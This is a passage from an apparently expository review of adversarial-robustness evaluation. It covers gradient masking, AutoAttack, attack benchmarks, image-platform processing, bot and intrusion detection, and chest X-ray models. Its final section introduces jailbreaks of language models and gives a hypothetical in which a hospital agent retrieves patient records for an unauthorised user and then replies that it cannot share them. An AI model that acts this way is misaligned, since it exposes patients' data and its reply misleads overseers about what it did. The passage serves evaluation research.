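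Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way it happens. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class, picks the class with the highest score, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 94%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the other two probabilities become smaller than $10^{-130}$, and a computer working at the usual precision stores them as zero. The gradient of the usual error measure, cross-entropy, is

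$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

With $p_y=1$ and every other probability at zero, the whole expression is zero, and an attack that follows it has nowhere to go.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD, the standard gradient search, was ineffective against it. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, was enough to get a much more accurate estimate. They also proposed an error measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

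$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the first class is correct, scores of 5, 2 and 1 give a value of −0.75, and so do scores of 500, 200 and 100.

### AutoAttack

The same paper introduced AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Pang and colleagues used to compare training settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other DLR. They begin with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if progress has stopped, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the others to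 fail. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks.

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, so the result doesn't depend on how much effort the evaluator puts into tuning the attack. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

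Part of the improvement came from changing the error measure from cross-entropy to DLR. On 43 classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under the self-adjusting version with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under the self-adjusting version with DLR. The first and last of these are both reasonable ways to attack the same classifiers, but their results differ by about six points.

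Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an expert would find by tailoring an attack to the defence. Scionis and colleagues add that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. It also tests one budget at a time, and evaluators can't use extra computing power to improve its estimate.

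### Robustness from data alone

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found a real reversal like the one between D and E. They wanted a set of training images that would make networks robust without adversarial training. Their method repeatedly adjusts the images so that a simplified model of a very wide network fitted to the adjusted images resists PGD attacks on unadjusted ones. They then trained ordinary networks on the adjusted images in the standard way. The table shows the robust accuracy of small convolutional networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

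| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adjusted images | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.82% | 88.77% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted images | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Networks trained on the adjusted images were more robust to PGD than adversarially trained networks on both datasets, and twice as robust on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, they had no robustness. They made extremely confident predictions on nearly every test image, and their gradients almost vanished around the images they classified correctly. The training data alone caused these misleading gradients, whereas in earlier cases designers had usually added something to the network, such as randomness or a rounding step.

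Tsilivis and colleagues then re-examined an influential 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks seemed fairly robust after standard training on a version of CIFAR-10 limited to patterns that survive attack. They reproduced the effect with PGD, under which a small convolutional network had 52.91% accuracy and a larger one, VGG11, had 34.64%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.00% and 0.40%. The result agrees with the later test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

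The original experiment supported the idea that attacks exploit faint predictive patterns. I think the re-examination weakens that support considerably but doesn't refute the idea. Such patterns could exist even if removing them doesn't protect a network against changes of 8/255, and Tsilivis and colleagues say only that the networks fail once the changes are large enough.

### Testing the attacks

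Papers that propose new attacks usually compare them with older ones, but the networks, budgets and amounts of computation differ from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks under equal conditions, using 102 implementations from the original code and public libraries. Each had the same maximum number of queries, counted as forward and backward passes through the network. AttackBench also keeps the best altered image an attack finds at any point, whereas many libraries return the last one.

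To score an attack $a$ on a network, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area $A_a$ under the curve. They draw a second curve, with area $A_*$, from the smallest harmful change that any of the attacks found for each image. The attack's optimality is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

where $\rho$ is accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the second curve reaches zero. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1.

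In an invented example, a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known changes that make it misclassify them are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One attack needs changes of 0.2 and 0.6 for the first two images and fails on the third. The areas are the average changes, with each change capped at $\varepsilon_0=0.6$ and the failure counted as 0.6, so $A_*=0.40$ and $A_a\approx0.47$. The attack's optimality is $(0.6-A_a)/(0.6-A_*)$, or about 67%. At a budget of 0.2 it would have looked perfect, because it succeeds on the only image where any known attack can.

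An attack's optimality can depend heavily on the code that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the results, reports that the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. It attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of error measure. The benchmark also revealed five programming errors, and some attacks crashed under certain conditions. Two teams could therefore name the same attack, test the same network at the same budget, and publish very different robust accuracies.

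Optimality is measured relative to the attacks in the comparison. If all of them miss a harmful change, the best one still scores 100%, so the measure can show that an attack is weak but not that it is strong.

### Building a better ensemble

Scionis and colleagues used AttackBench's measure to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it. One run of such an attack gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack must be rerun for each perturbation budget. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries where they raise average optimality most per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image.

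They chose the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. Average optimality in the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice carried over well to defences from the same sources. The table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack at the standard budgets.

| Type of change | Defences, out of 30, with equal or lower robust accuracy than under AutoAttack | Average difference on the 13 new defences |
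| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 20 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 29 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest improvement on a new defence was for ℓ2 changes, where robust accuracy on one ImageNet network fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. For ℓ∞ changes, the type most researchers in the field study, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the standard budget. Its ℓ∞ scores for these networks are probably close to what current attacks can achieve.

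All the attacks in the new ensembles rely on gradients, so they may overestimate the robustness of a defence whose gradients are misleading. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't use gradients. Until someone does, AutoAttack is safer for testing an unfamiliar kind of defence because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

They also propose a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, developers can reject the new defence, because further queries can only lower its curve. This reasoning holds as long as the 12,000-query ensemble is the agreed test. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, so a better attack could still push it below the new defence's curve.

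Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under each one's curve, which avoids picking a budget. On CIFAR-10, the network that came first of 20 under ℓ∞ was 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. The area is an average over budgets, so it can hide the fact that a defence does well against small changes and badly against large ones.

### Attacks built from parts

The attacks in these comparisons are mostly ones that researchers had already published. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight known attacks apart and recombined the pieces. Each attack in their scheme is a choice of:

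- an error measure (four options, one of which just uses the score of the correct class);
- a saliency map, which weights input values by their influence on the classes (three options, including none);
- the type of change, ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ (three options);
- an optimiser, the rule for taking steps (four options);
- a random starting point, or not;
- a change of variables that keeps values within the permitted range, or not.

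This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran the attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks for seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites, and one of malware. The attacker knew the network fully, and any wrong label counted as a success.

They measured an attack's effort as the size of the change plus $\theta$ times the computing time. They raised $\theta$ in steps from 0, where computing time doesn't count, to 2. As in AttackBench, they scored each attack by the area between its curve and the best curve all the attacks together could produce. No single attack was best at every budget.

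They first tried a more traditional measure on MNIST, the budget an attack needs to push accuracy below 1%. The best new attack needed a 41% smaller budget than the best known attack for ℓ0 changes, 50% smaller for ℓ2 and 8% smaller for ℓ∞. But two known ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, counted as total failures under this measure because neither got accuracy below 1%, even though both cut it steeply with almost no change to the image.

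Sheatsley and colleagues then asked whether a ranking of the 576 attacks in one setting predicts the ranking in another. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Within one type of change, rankings stayed fairly similar as the weight on computing time varied. They barely changed for ℓ∞, but for ℓ0 they differed clearly depending on whether time was counted at all. Rankings for one type of change were poor predictors of rankings for another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞.

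The results across datasets were more mixed. When time was not counted, rankings under ℓ∞ carried over almost perfectly from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST and from one collection of network traffic to the other. Rankings carried over between most datasets under ℓ0, but only moderately under ℓ2. CIFAR-10's rankings did not match any other dataset's under any type of change. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of its images, which have about four times as many values as MNIST's. CIFAR-10 is also the only one of the seven datasets with colour photographs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

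Attack rankings on image data carried over poorly from ordinary to adversarially trained networks. In one MNIST comparison that measured changes by ℓ2 norm and ignored computing time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chooses an attack because it works well on undefended networks may therefore test a defence with one of the weakest attacks and report a robust accuracy that is far too high.

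Which loss function worked better also depended on the defence. Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of matched comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary networks. Croce and Hein had found DLR better on average. The results are compatible because the two groups tested different defences. Many of those Croce and Hein tested had misleading gradients, which DLR handles better, while Sheatsley and colleagues used standard adversarial training, which itself relies on cross-entropy. An ensemble that includes both losses is less likely to fail on either kind of defence.

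### The choice of test data

Even a perfect attack leaves some uncertainty, because the test data are only a sample. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) studied this uncertainty in *Beyond Robustness* using decision trees, which classify a record by comparing its values with a series of thresholds. For small groups of trees, a program can check every permitted change to a record, so it can calculate robust accuracy exactly for the records tested, without the overestimate that a weak attack would give.

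The experiments used three datasets, on diabetes, breast cancer and RNA, with values scaled from 0 to 1. For each dataset, 100 new test sets were made by replacing every test record with a random one close to it. The attacker could alter one value per record by a limited amount. The table gives the lowest and highest results for groups of seven trees at the largest replacement distance, which was 0.08 for breast cancer and 0.04 for the other two datasets.

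| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 68.8% to 72.7% | 63.0% to 70.1% | 67.5% to 73.4% |
| RNA | 76.8% to 77.5% | 65.0% to 68.6% | 70.3% to 72.3% |
| Breast cancer | 93.3% to 97.0% | 90.4% to 96.3% | 90.4% to 95.6% |

Robust accuracy changed more than ordinary accuracy in every case. On the original breast-cancer test set, the model with robust training scored 95.6% and the model with standard training scored 92.6%, but across the new test sets their scores covered almost the same range. This similarity doesn't show that the lead would often reverse, because a fair comparison tests both models on the same records, and their scores may rise and fall together.

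Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast with ordinary accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues considered only cases in which ordinary accuracy stayed roughly the same, which limited how much it could vary. The new test sets also aren't fresh samples from the population. With standard training on the RNA data, the lowest robust accuracy fell steadily from 67.6% to 65.0% as the replacement distance grew, while the highest stayed near the original 68.6%. Part of that range seems to come from noise that moves records closer to the trees' thresholds, rather than from chance in sampling.

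One proposed remedy is a stricter measure called resilience. A record counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted attack and also gives stable answers, under attack, for every possible record within a chosen distance. The robustly trained group of seven trees had a robust accuracy of 71.4% on the diabetes data. At a distance of 0.01, its resilience is provably at least 66.2%, and the least favourable nearby records found put it at no more than 67.5%. About four to five percentage points of the original score therefore depended on which records were in the test set.

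## Platforms and operating conditions

The replacement records that Calzavara and colleagues used were all close to the originals. A deployed system can receive inputs that differ far more from its test data. For example, researchers might test a detector of AI-generated pictures on files straight from the image generator. On a social network, users photograph screens, the site compresses their uploads, and new generators keep appearing. Most of the pictures are also real, and wrongly flagging a news photograph may do more harm than missing a fake. Each of these differences in platform and operating context can change a robustness finding even if the network stays the same.

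### Artificial and natural changes

Researchers often imitate such conditions by adding noise, blur or fog to existing test images. The edited images need no new labels, but a network that classifies them correctly may still fail on unedited photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), using 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings. The artificial changes included 38 corruptions and both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The natural changes came from unedited images, including ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt test set from section one), photographs of objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames that look alike to people.

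Networks that do better on the standard test set usually do better on a new one too. A robustness method can therefore seem to work just because it produced a more accurate network. Taori and colleagues removed this influence by fitting a trend to 78 networks trained without any robustness method. A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy the trend predicts:

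$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the trend.

Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts scores on the new set of 68% for the first network and 79% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3. The second network still classifies slightly more of the new images correctly, so it is the better choice for those images.

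A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from adding the method to a given network. On the two video tests, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training gave higher accuracy on both tests.

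Most robustness methods did little to help networks handle natural changes between datasets. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the most accurate networks trained this way gained only about one or two points of effective robustness. One network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained no effective robustness.

Results on artificial changes were also poor predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with correlations of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. One likely reason is that corruptions alter the pixels of an existing photograph, while a new source of photographs can also change the scene, the type of object and the lighting. Another is that a network can learn to handle one edit without becoming more robust in general. Scores on blurred or brightened images were among the better predictors, yet networks trained on such images had no substantial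 effective robustness on the natural datasets.

The most accurate networks were nearly all within about two points of the ImageNetV2 trend. I suspect this also contributed to the low correlations, because even a good measure of natural robustness would have had little variation to explain. Effective robustness varied much more on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and some training on artificial changes helped there. A combination of two image-editing methods gained 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7.

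Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions protected a network against the others. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of protection produced six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then drew many random selections of corruptions and checked how well 21 networks' results on each selection predicted their results on five natural datasets.

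| Corruptions in the test | Average correlation, five natural datasets | Correlation with ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 | 0.702 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-P, sequences of slightly altered images | 0.650 | 0.920 |
| Six, from two groups | 0.668 | 0.691 |
| Six, one from each group | 0.716 | 0.751 |
| Eighteen, three from each group | 0.748 | 0.785 |

Selections that covered more groups predicted natural robustness better on average. But the two existing sets did better on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. With 21 networks, the sampling error on a single correlation is about 0.1, so the lead of 0.748 over 0.702 may depend on which networks they chose.

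Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy without subtracting a trend, so their correlations are not comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the networks had similar ordinary accuracy, but the networks range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general ability may account for part of the correlation. The reply is evidence that a varied set of corruptions is a better test than a narrow one, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

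Laugros and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur predicted robustness to real blur very well. An artificial test may work best when it copies the process that alters inputs in real use. Researchers can check this on social networks, because much of what these platforms do to an image is compression and resizing.

### What a platform does to an image

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent 60,000 real and AI-generated images through Facebook, X and Telegram and compared the files before and after. All three platforms compress images with JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. A lower JPEG quality factor means stronger compression.

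| Platform | JPEG quality factor | Resizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 61 to 92, depending on the image | Reduces widths above 720 pixels to 720 |
| X | 87 | Reduces widths above 1,200 pixels to 1,200 |
| Telegram | 85 | Reduces heights above 800 pixels to 800 |

X leaves images of up to 768×768 pixels untouched. A picture of 1,024×1,024 pixels shrinks to 720×720 on Facebook and 800×800 on Telegram, while on X it keeps its size but loses some detail to compression. A picture of 512×512 pixels keeps its size on all three and passes through X unchanged. These settings may change. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier description of Facebook that put the limit for resizing at 2,048 pixels. The upload route may explain the difference, or Facebook may have changed its procedure.

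Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors of AI-generated images on unshared pictures, then tested them on both unshared and shared ones. The table gives the share of artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2 that four of the detectors caught. The training data for all the detectors included faces from this generator.

| Detector | Not shared | Facebook | Telegram | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
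| NPR | 100% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| P2G | 93% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| R50-ND | 100% | 85% | 93% | 100% |
| CLIP-D | 94% | 80% | 88% | 91% |

NPR and R50-ND performed equally well on the unshared faces, but after the faces were shared on Facebook, NPR caught none and R50-ND caught 85%. NPR looks for relations between neighbouring pixels that image generators leave behind, and compression and resizing disturb these relations. X doesn't alter small images. On small images from two older generators, NPR caught about 42% both before sharing and after sharing on X, but only 6% to 11% after sharing on Facebook or Telegram. The platforms' processing therefore almost certainly caused NPR's failures.

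Training included JPEG-compressed images for R50-ND and CLIP-D but not for P2G. This fits the idea that artificial changes are useful when they copy the real process, although the detectors also differ in other ways.

A detector can catch more fakes after sharing simply because it has become more likely to call any picture fake. A fifth detector, MISLNet, caught none of the unshared faces from a newer generator, StyleGAN3, but 78% of them after Facebook had processed them. After the same processing, the share of real faces it recognised as real fell from 99% to 41% on one of the two collections of real photographs.

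Processing can also ruin an attack. Liu and colleagues altered images with a standard attack that fooled the target network every time before upload. After upload to Facebook, 12% to 27.5% of the images still fooled the network, depending on the network and dataset. The figure was 22% on WeChat and 20% on QQ, two Chinese platforms. For the one network tested on all three platforms, the attack altered the images four to five times as much in the WeChat and QQ tests as in the Facebook test, so the percentages may understate how much of an attack WeChat and QQ remove. The test sets were small, with 200 images for Facebook, 100 for WeChat and 50 for QQ.

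This attack had a 100% success rate in the laboratory but worked far less often on a platform. When Liu and colleagues optimised it against a simulation of each platform's processing, however, between 60% and 88% of the altered images still worked after upload. A threat model for an online system therefore needs to state whether the attacker has adapted the attack to the platform.

### Cameras and scanners

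Images also change when people print, photograph or scan them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 17 detectors on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures, each in three versions. The first was the original file. For the second, they sent the picture two to six times through messaging and social platforms. For the third, they scanned or photographed a printout, or photographed the picture on a screen or as a projection.

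The table averages each detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on AI-generated ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Original | After sharing | After re-capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRCT-ConvB | 94.5% | 94.0% | 80.3% |
| DIRE | 94.0% | 94.1% | 50.2% |
| SAFE | 93.3% | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| AIDE | 78.9% | 76.7% | 79.6% |

Sharing the images did not hurt DIRE's performance, but re-capturing them cut the proportion of AI-generated pictures it detected from 89.7% to 1.4%. Testing only on shared images would not have revealed this failure. AIDE was 15 points behind DIRE on the original files but 29 points ahead after re-capture. Li and colleagues think AIDE held up because it relies partly on what a picture shows, which survives printing and photographing better than fine pixel patterns do. DRCT-ConvB was best or nearly best on the original, shared and re-captured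 images, so some of the ranking did carry over.

In a separate test, 192 people were also about 14 points less accurate on shared or re-captured pictures than on originals. After seeing a few examples, they improved by 9 to 15 points on the re-captured ones.

Li and colleagues used several cameras as well as scanners but pooled the results, so their study can't show how much a detector's accuracy varies from one camera to another. It is even weaker evidence about sensors on cars or drones. To find out whether a robustness result for one camera holds for its replacement, a carmaker would need recordings of the same scenes from both. Otherwise, a difference in weather or traffic could look like a difference between cameras.

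### New authors and new networks

Even if the platform processed every input identically, the inputs would change with the people or programs producing them. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, studied automated accounts that post text written by language models. They collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages by real Reddit and Telegram users. For each message, they had language models write a substitute at the same point in the discussion, imitating the user's interests and, in half of the conditions, the user's earlier messages. They trained detectors to distinguish the real messages from the substitutes and tested the detectors on messages by other users.

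The outside test was Fox8-23, a collection of posts from Twitter accounts, some of which had revealed that they were run by AI. The table shows how well each detector separated AI-written text from human text, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The first three detectors are different language models trained on the new data. The fourth was trained on an older dataset, MultiSocial, on which it scored 0.974.

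| Detector | New data, per message | Fox8-23, per message | Fox8-23, per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Trained on MultiSocial | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |

On single messages, the three new detectors' scores fell by about 0.25, more than half of their advantage over chance (0.5). They still did better than the older detector. Training on imitations of individual users seems to have helped, although the new data could also be closer to Fox8-23 in other ways.

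The last column shows the results when Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the messages from an account. A platform usually wants to find automated accounts, so this may be the more relevant test. Averaging helps because a bot's messages score only slightly higher than a person's, and chance errors partly cancel over many messages. With 20 messages per account, mBERT already reached about 0.97. I calculate that it would have reached about 0.995 if its scores were normally distributed and its errors were independent, so errors on messages from the same account are probably correlated.

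The fall from 0.97 to about 0.71 is therefore real, but the detectors can still be useful on unfamiliar bots if they have more than one message to work with. The near-perfect results for accounts may not predict performance on other bots, because bots that reveal themselves are relatively easy to find.

Network intrusion detection has a similar problem. An intrusion detector classifies computer traffic as normal or as part of an attack, and what counts as normal differs between an office and a factory. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 paper, trained three models on one dataset, UNSW-NB15, and tested them on another, TON_IoT, then did the reverse. The random forest performed best of the three when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its performance dropped sharply when it was tested on the other, whichever dataset it was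 trained on.

Testing in both directions strengthens the design, because one dataset might be harder than the other. But the two datasets share only seven features, so the models had less information in the cross-dataset tests than in the ordinary ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from the missing features rather than the change of network. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also need to test the models within each dataset using only those seven features.

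Missing features are probably not the whole explanation. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews several other experiments. In one, four classifiers trained on data from a company network were nearly perfect on that dataset but no better than chance on three variants. The researchers attributed this to anomalies peculiar to individual datasets. In another, which used three industrial network datasets, moving a model to a different dataset lowered its macro-F1 by up to 30 points. Macro-F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives every class equal weight.

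Detection transfers better for some kinds of attack than for others. *NIDS Neural Networks Using Sliding Time Window Data Processing with Trainable Activations* (2024) describes neural networks trained on one dataset and tested, without retraining, on the researchers' own dataset. Results on the second dataset varied drastically between training runs that differed only in the random seed. However, some of the neural networks caught more than 99% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open ports, on both datasets. The researchers explain such results by comparing the distributions of feature values in the two datasets. A port scan probably looks much the same on any computer network, since it consists of many connection attempts in quick succession.

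### How common each class is

Test sets often contain equal numbers of each class, but real platforms rarely do. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested whether three small language models could tell 1,000 bots from 1,000 real users on Twitter by their profiles and posts. The last column of the table is my calculation for a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, assuming the models catch the same share of bots and wrongly flag the same share of real users as in the test.

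| Model | Bots caught | Real users flagged | Accuracy, 50% bots | Accuracy, 5% bots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 99.3% | 17.7% | 91% | 83% |
| Gemma | 86.5% | 8.0% | 89% | 92% |
| Mistral | 4.5% | 0.6% | 52% | 95% |

Llama is the most accurate model in the balanced test and the least accurate on the platform. Mistral is the most accurate there even though it misses almost every bot. Accuracy is a poor metric when one class is rare, since a model on this platform can be right 95% of the time by calling every account human.

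A flagged account is also less likely to be a bot on the platform than in the balanced test. In the test, about 85% of the accounts Llama flags are bots. On the platform, 10,000 accounts would include 500 bots, and Llama would flag nearly all of them along with about 1,680 real users, so only 23% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

Among those 10,000 accounts, Gemma would miss about 64 more bots than Llama but flag about 920 fewer real users. Llama is therefore the better choice only if missing a bot does more than about 14 times as much harm as flagging a real user. That might be true if a flag just sends the account to a human reviewer, but probably not if it suspends the account.

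### Chest X-rays

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. All 16 used a single dataset, and nine used a single architecture. Several reported that attacks succeed about 100% of the time.

Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models that recognise 18 diseases, using 5,120 images from each of the NIH, CheXpert and PadChest X-ray collections. Six of the models had the same architecture but different training data. The main attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, and experts may disagree about which is most likely, so the researchers counted how many of the $k$ most likely true diagnoses were among the model's $k$ most likely predictions, for $k=1$ and $k=3$. The table lists the training data of the highest-scoring model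 in each case.

| Source of test images | Best model, top diagnosis | Best model, top three diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | NIH (13.8%) | PadChest (34.9%) |
| CheXpert | NIH (34.4%) | NIH (43.0%) |
| PadChest | MIMIC, a fourth collection (17.5%) | PadChest (53.6%) |

Training on images from the same source did not reliably help. On CheXpert images, the CheXpert model kept 0.9% of the top diagnoses, while the NIH model kept 34.4%. A model trained on all three collections did not come first in any column.

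The ranking of architectures also changed. Ghamizi and colleagues compared a DenseNet-121 with a ResNet-50, both trained on the combined data. For the top diagnosis, the DenseNet did better on NIH and CheXpert images, and the ResNet did better on PadChest images. For the top three diagnoses, the ResNet also did better on CheXpert images, by 30.9% to 19.1%.

A second attack accounted for the severity of errors by pushing each prediction towards diseases that rarely occur with the original one. The risk score is high when the model gives such diseases a high probability. On NIH images, the model trained on PadChest kept the most correct diagnoses among its top three, but also had the highest risk score, 0.27 to 0.28. The NIH model had the lowest, 0.17 to 0.18. A hospital could therefore choose either model, depending on which metric it used.

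The risk score is only a rough measure of harm. Confusing two diseases that rarely occur together does little damage if both need the same treatment. Ghamizi and colleagues discuss differences in treatment but do not include them in the score.

I am also cautious about the rankings because the attack seems to have been too weak. When the researchers raised the attack budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy on the top diagnosis rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the search must have missed harmful changes, as Ghamizi and colleagues suspect. It may have missed more for some models than for others, so a stronger attack could change the rankings. The study is still good evidence that one dataset and one metric are not enough.

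### Changes over time

Orenstein and Birman repeated their bot-detection test about six months later.

| Model | Accuracy, first and second test | Bots caught | Real users flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 90.8%, then 84.9% | 99.3%, then 84.0% | 17.7%, then 14.2% |
| Gemma | 89.3%, then 79.5% | 86.5%, then 64.9% | 8.0%, then 6.0% |
| Mistral | 52.0%, then 51.2% | 4.5%, then 2.7% | 0.6%, then 0.3% |

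With 2,000 accounts, the drops for Llama and Gemma are too large to be sampling error, but Mistral's could be. Orenstein and Birman suspect that updates to the models caused the decline. That is possible, but they ran the models on their own computer, where a model changes only if someone installs a new version of it or of the software around it. They did not test these possibilities separately, so the cause remains uncertain. New bot behaviour is an unlikely explanation, since the accounts came from a dataset published years earlier.

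All three models flagged fewer bots and fewer real users in the second test. Whether that is worse depends on how common bots are. On the platform with 5% bots, Llama's accuracy would have risen from 83% to 86% because it would have flagged fewer real users, but it would also have missed about 80 of the 500 bots instead of about four.

Developers can retrain a detector when its inputs change, as the researchers in section four did every month with their malware detectors, but retraining on old kinds of attack may not prepare it for new ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best detector scored 0.978 on messages from an 8-billion-parameter language model and 0.961 on messages from a 235-billion-parameter one. The Fox8-23 accounts date from before language models could write this well, so even the account-level results may overstate how well the detectors would do against bots in 2026.

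## Language models in chat, with tools and in teams

The bots in the previous section only wrote messages. Many language models can now also look up records, move money or edit files, so testing what they write no longer covers everything they can do. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around that training with inputs called jailbreaks. In this field, "robust" usually means that a model keeps to its safety rules despite jailbreaks.

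In the experiments below, an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a patient database or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its settings, and other software carries it out. The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the user's request. A high rate is desirable for harmful requests but a fault for harmless ones.

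Suppose someone without permission asks a hospital's AI agent for patient records. The agent retrieves the records from the database, then replies that it can't share patient data. A test based only on the reply would count this as a refusal, so researchers have to measure replies and tool calls separately.

### Refusing in words after acting

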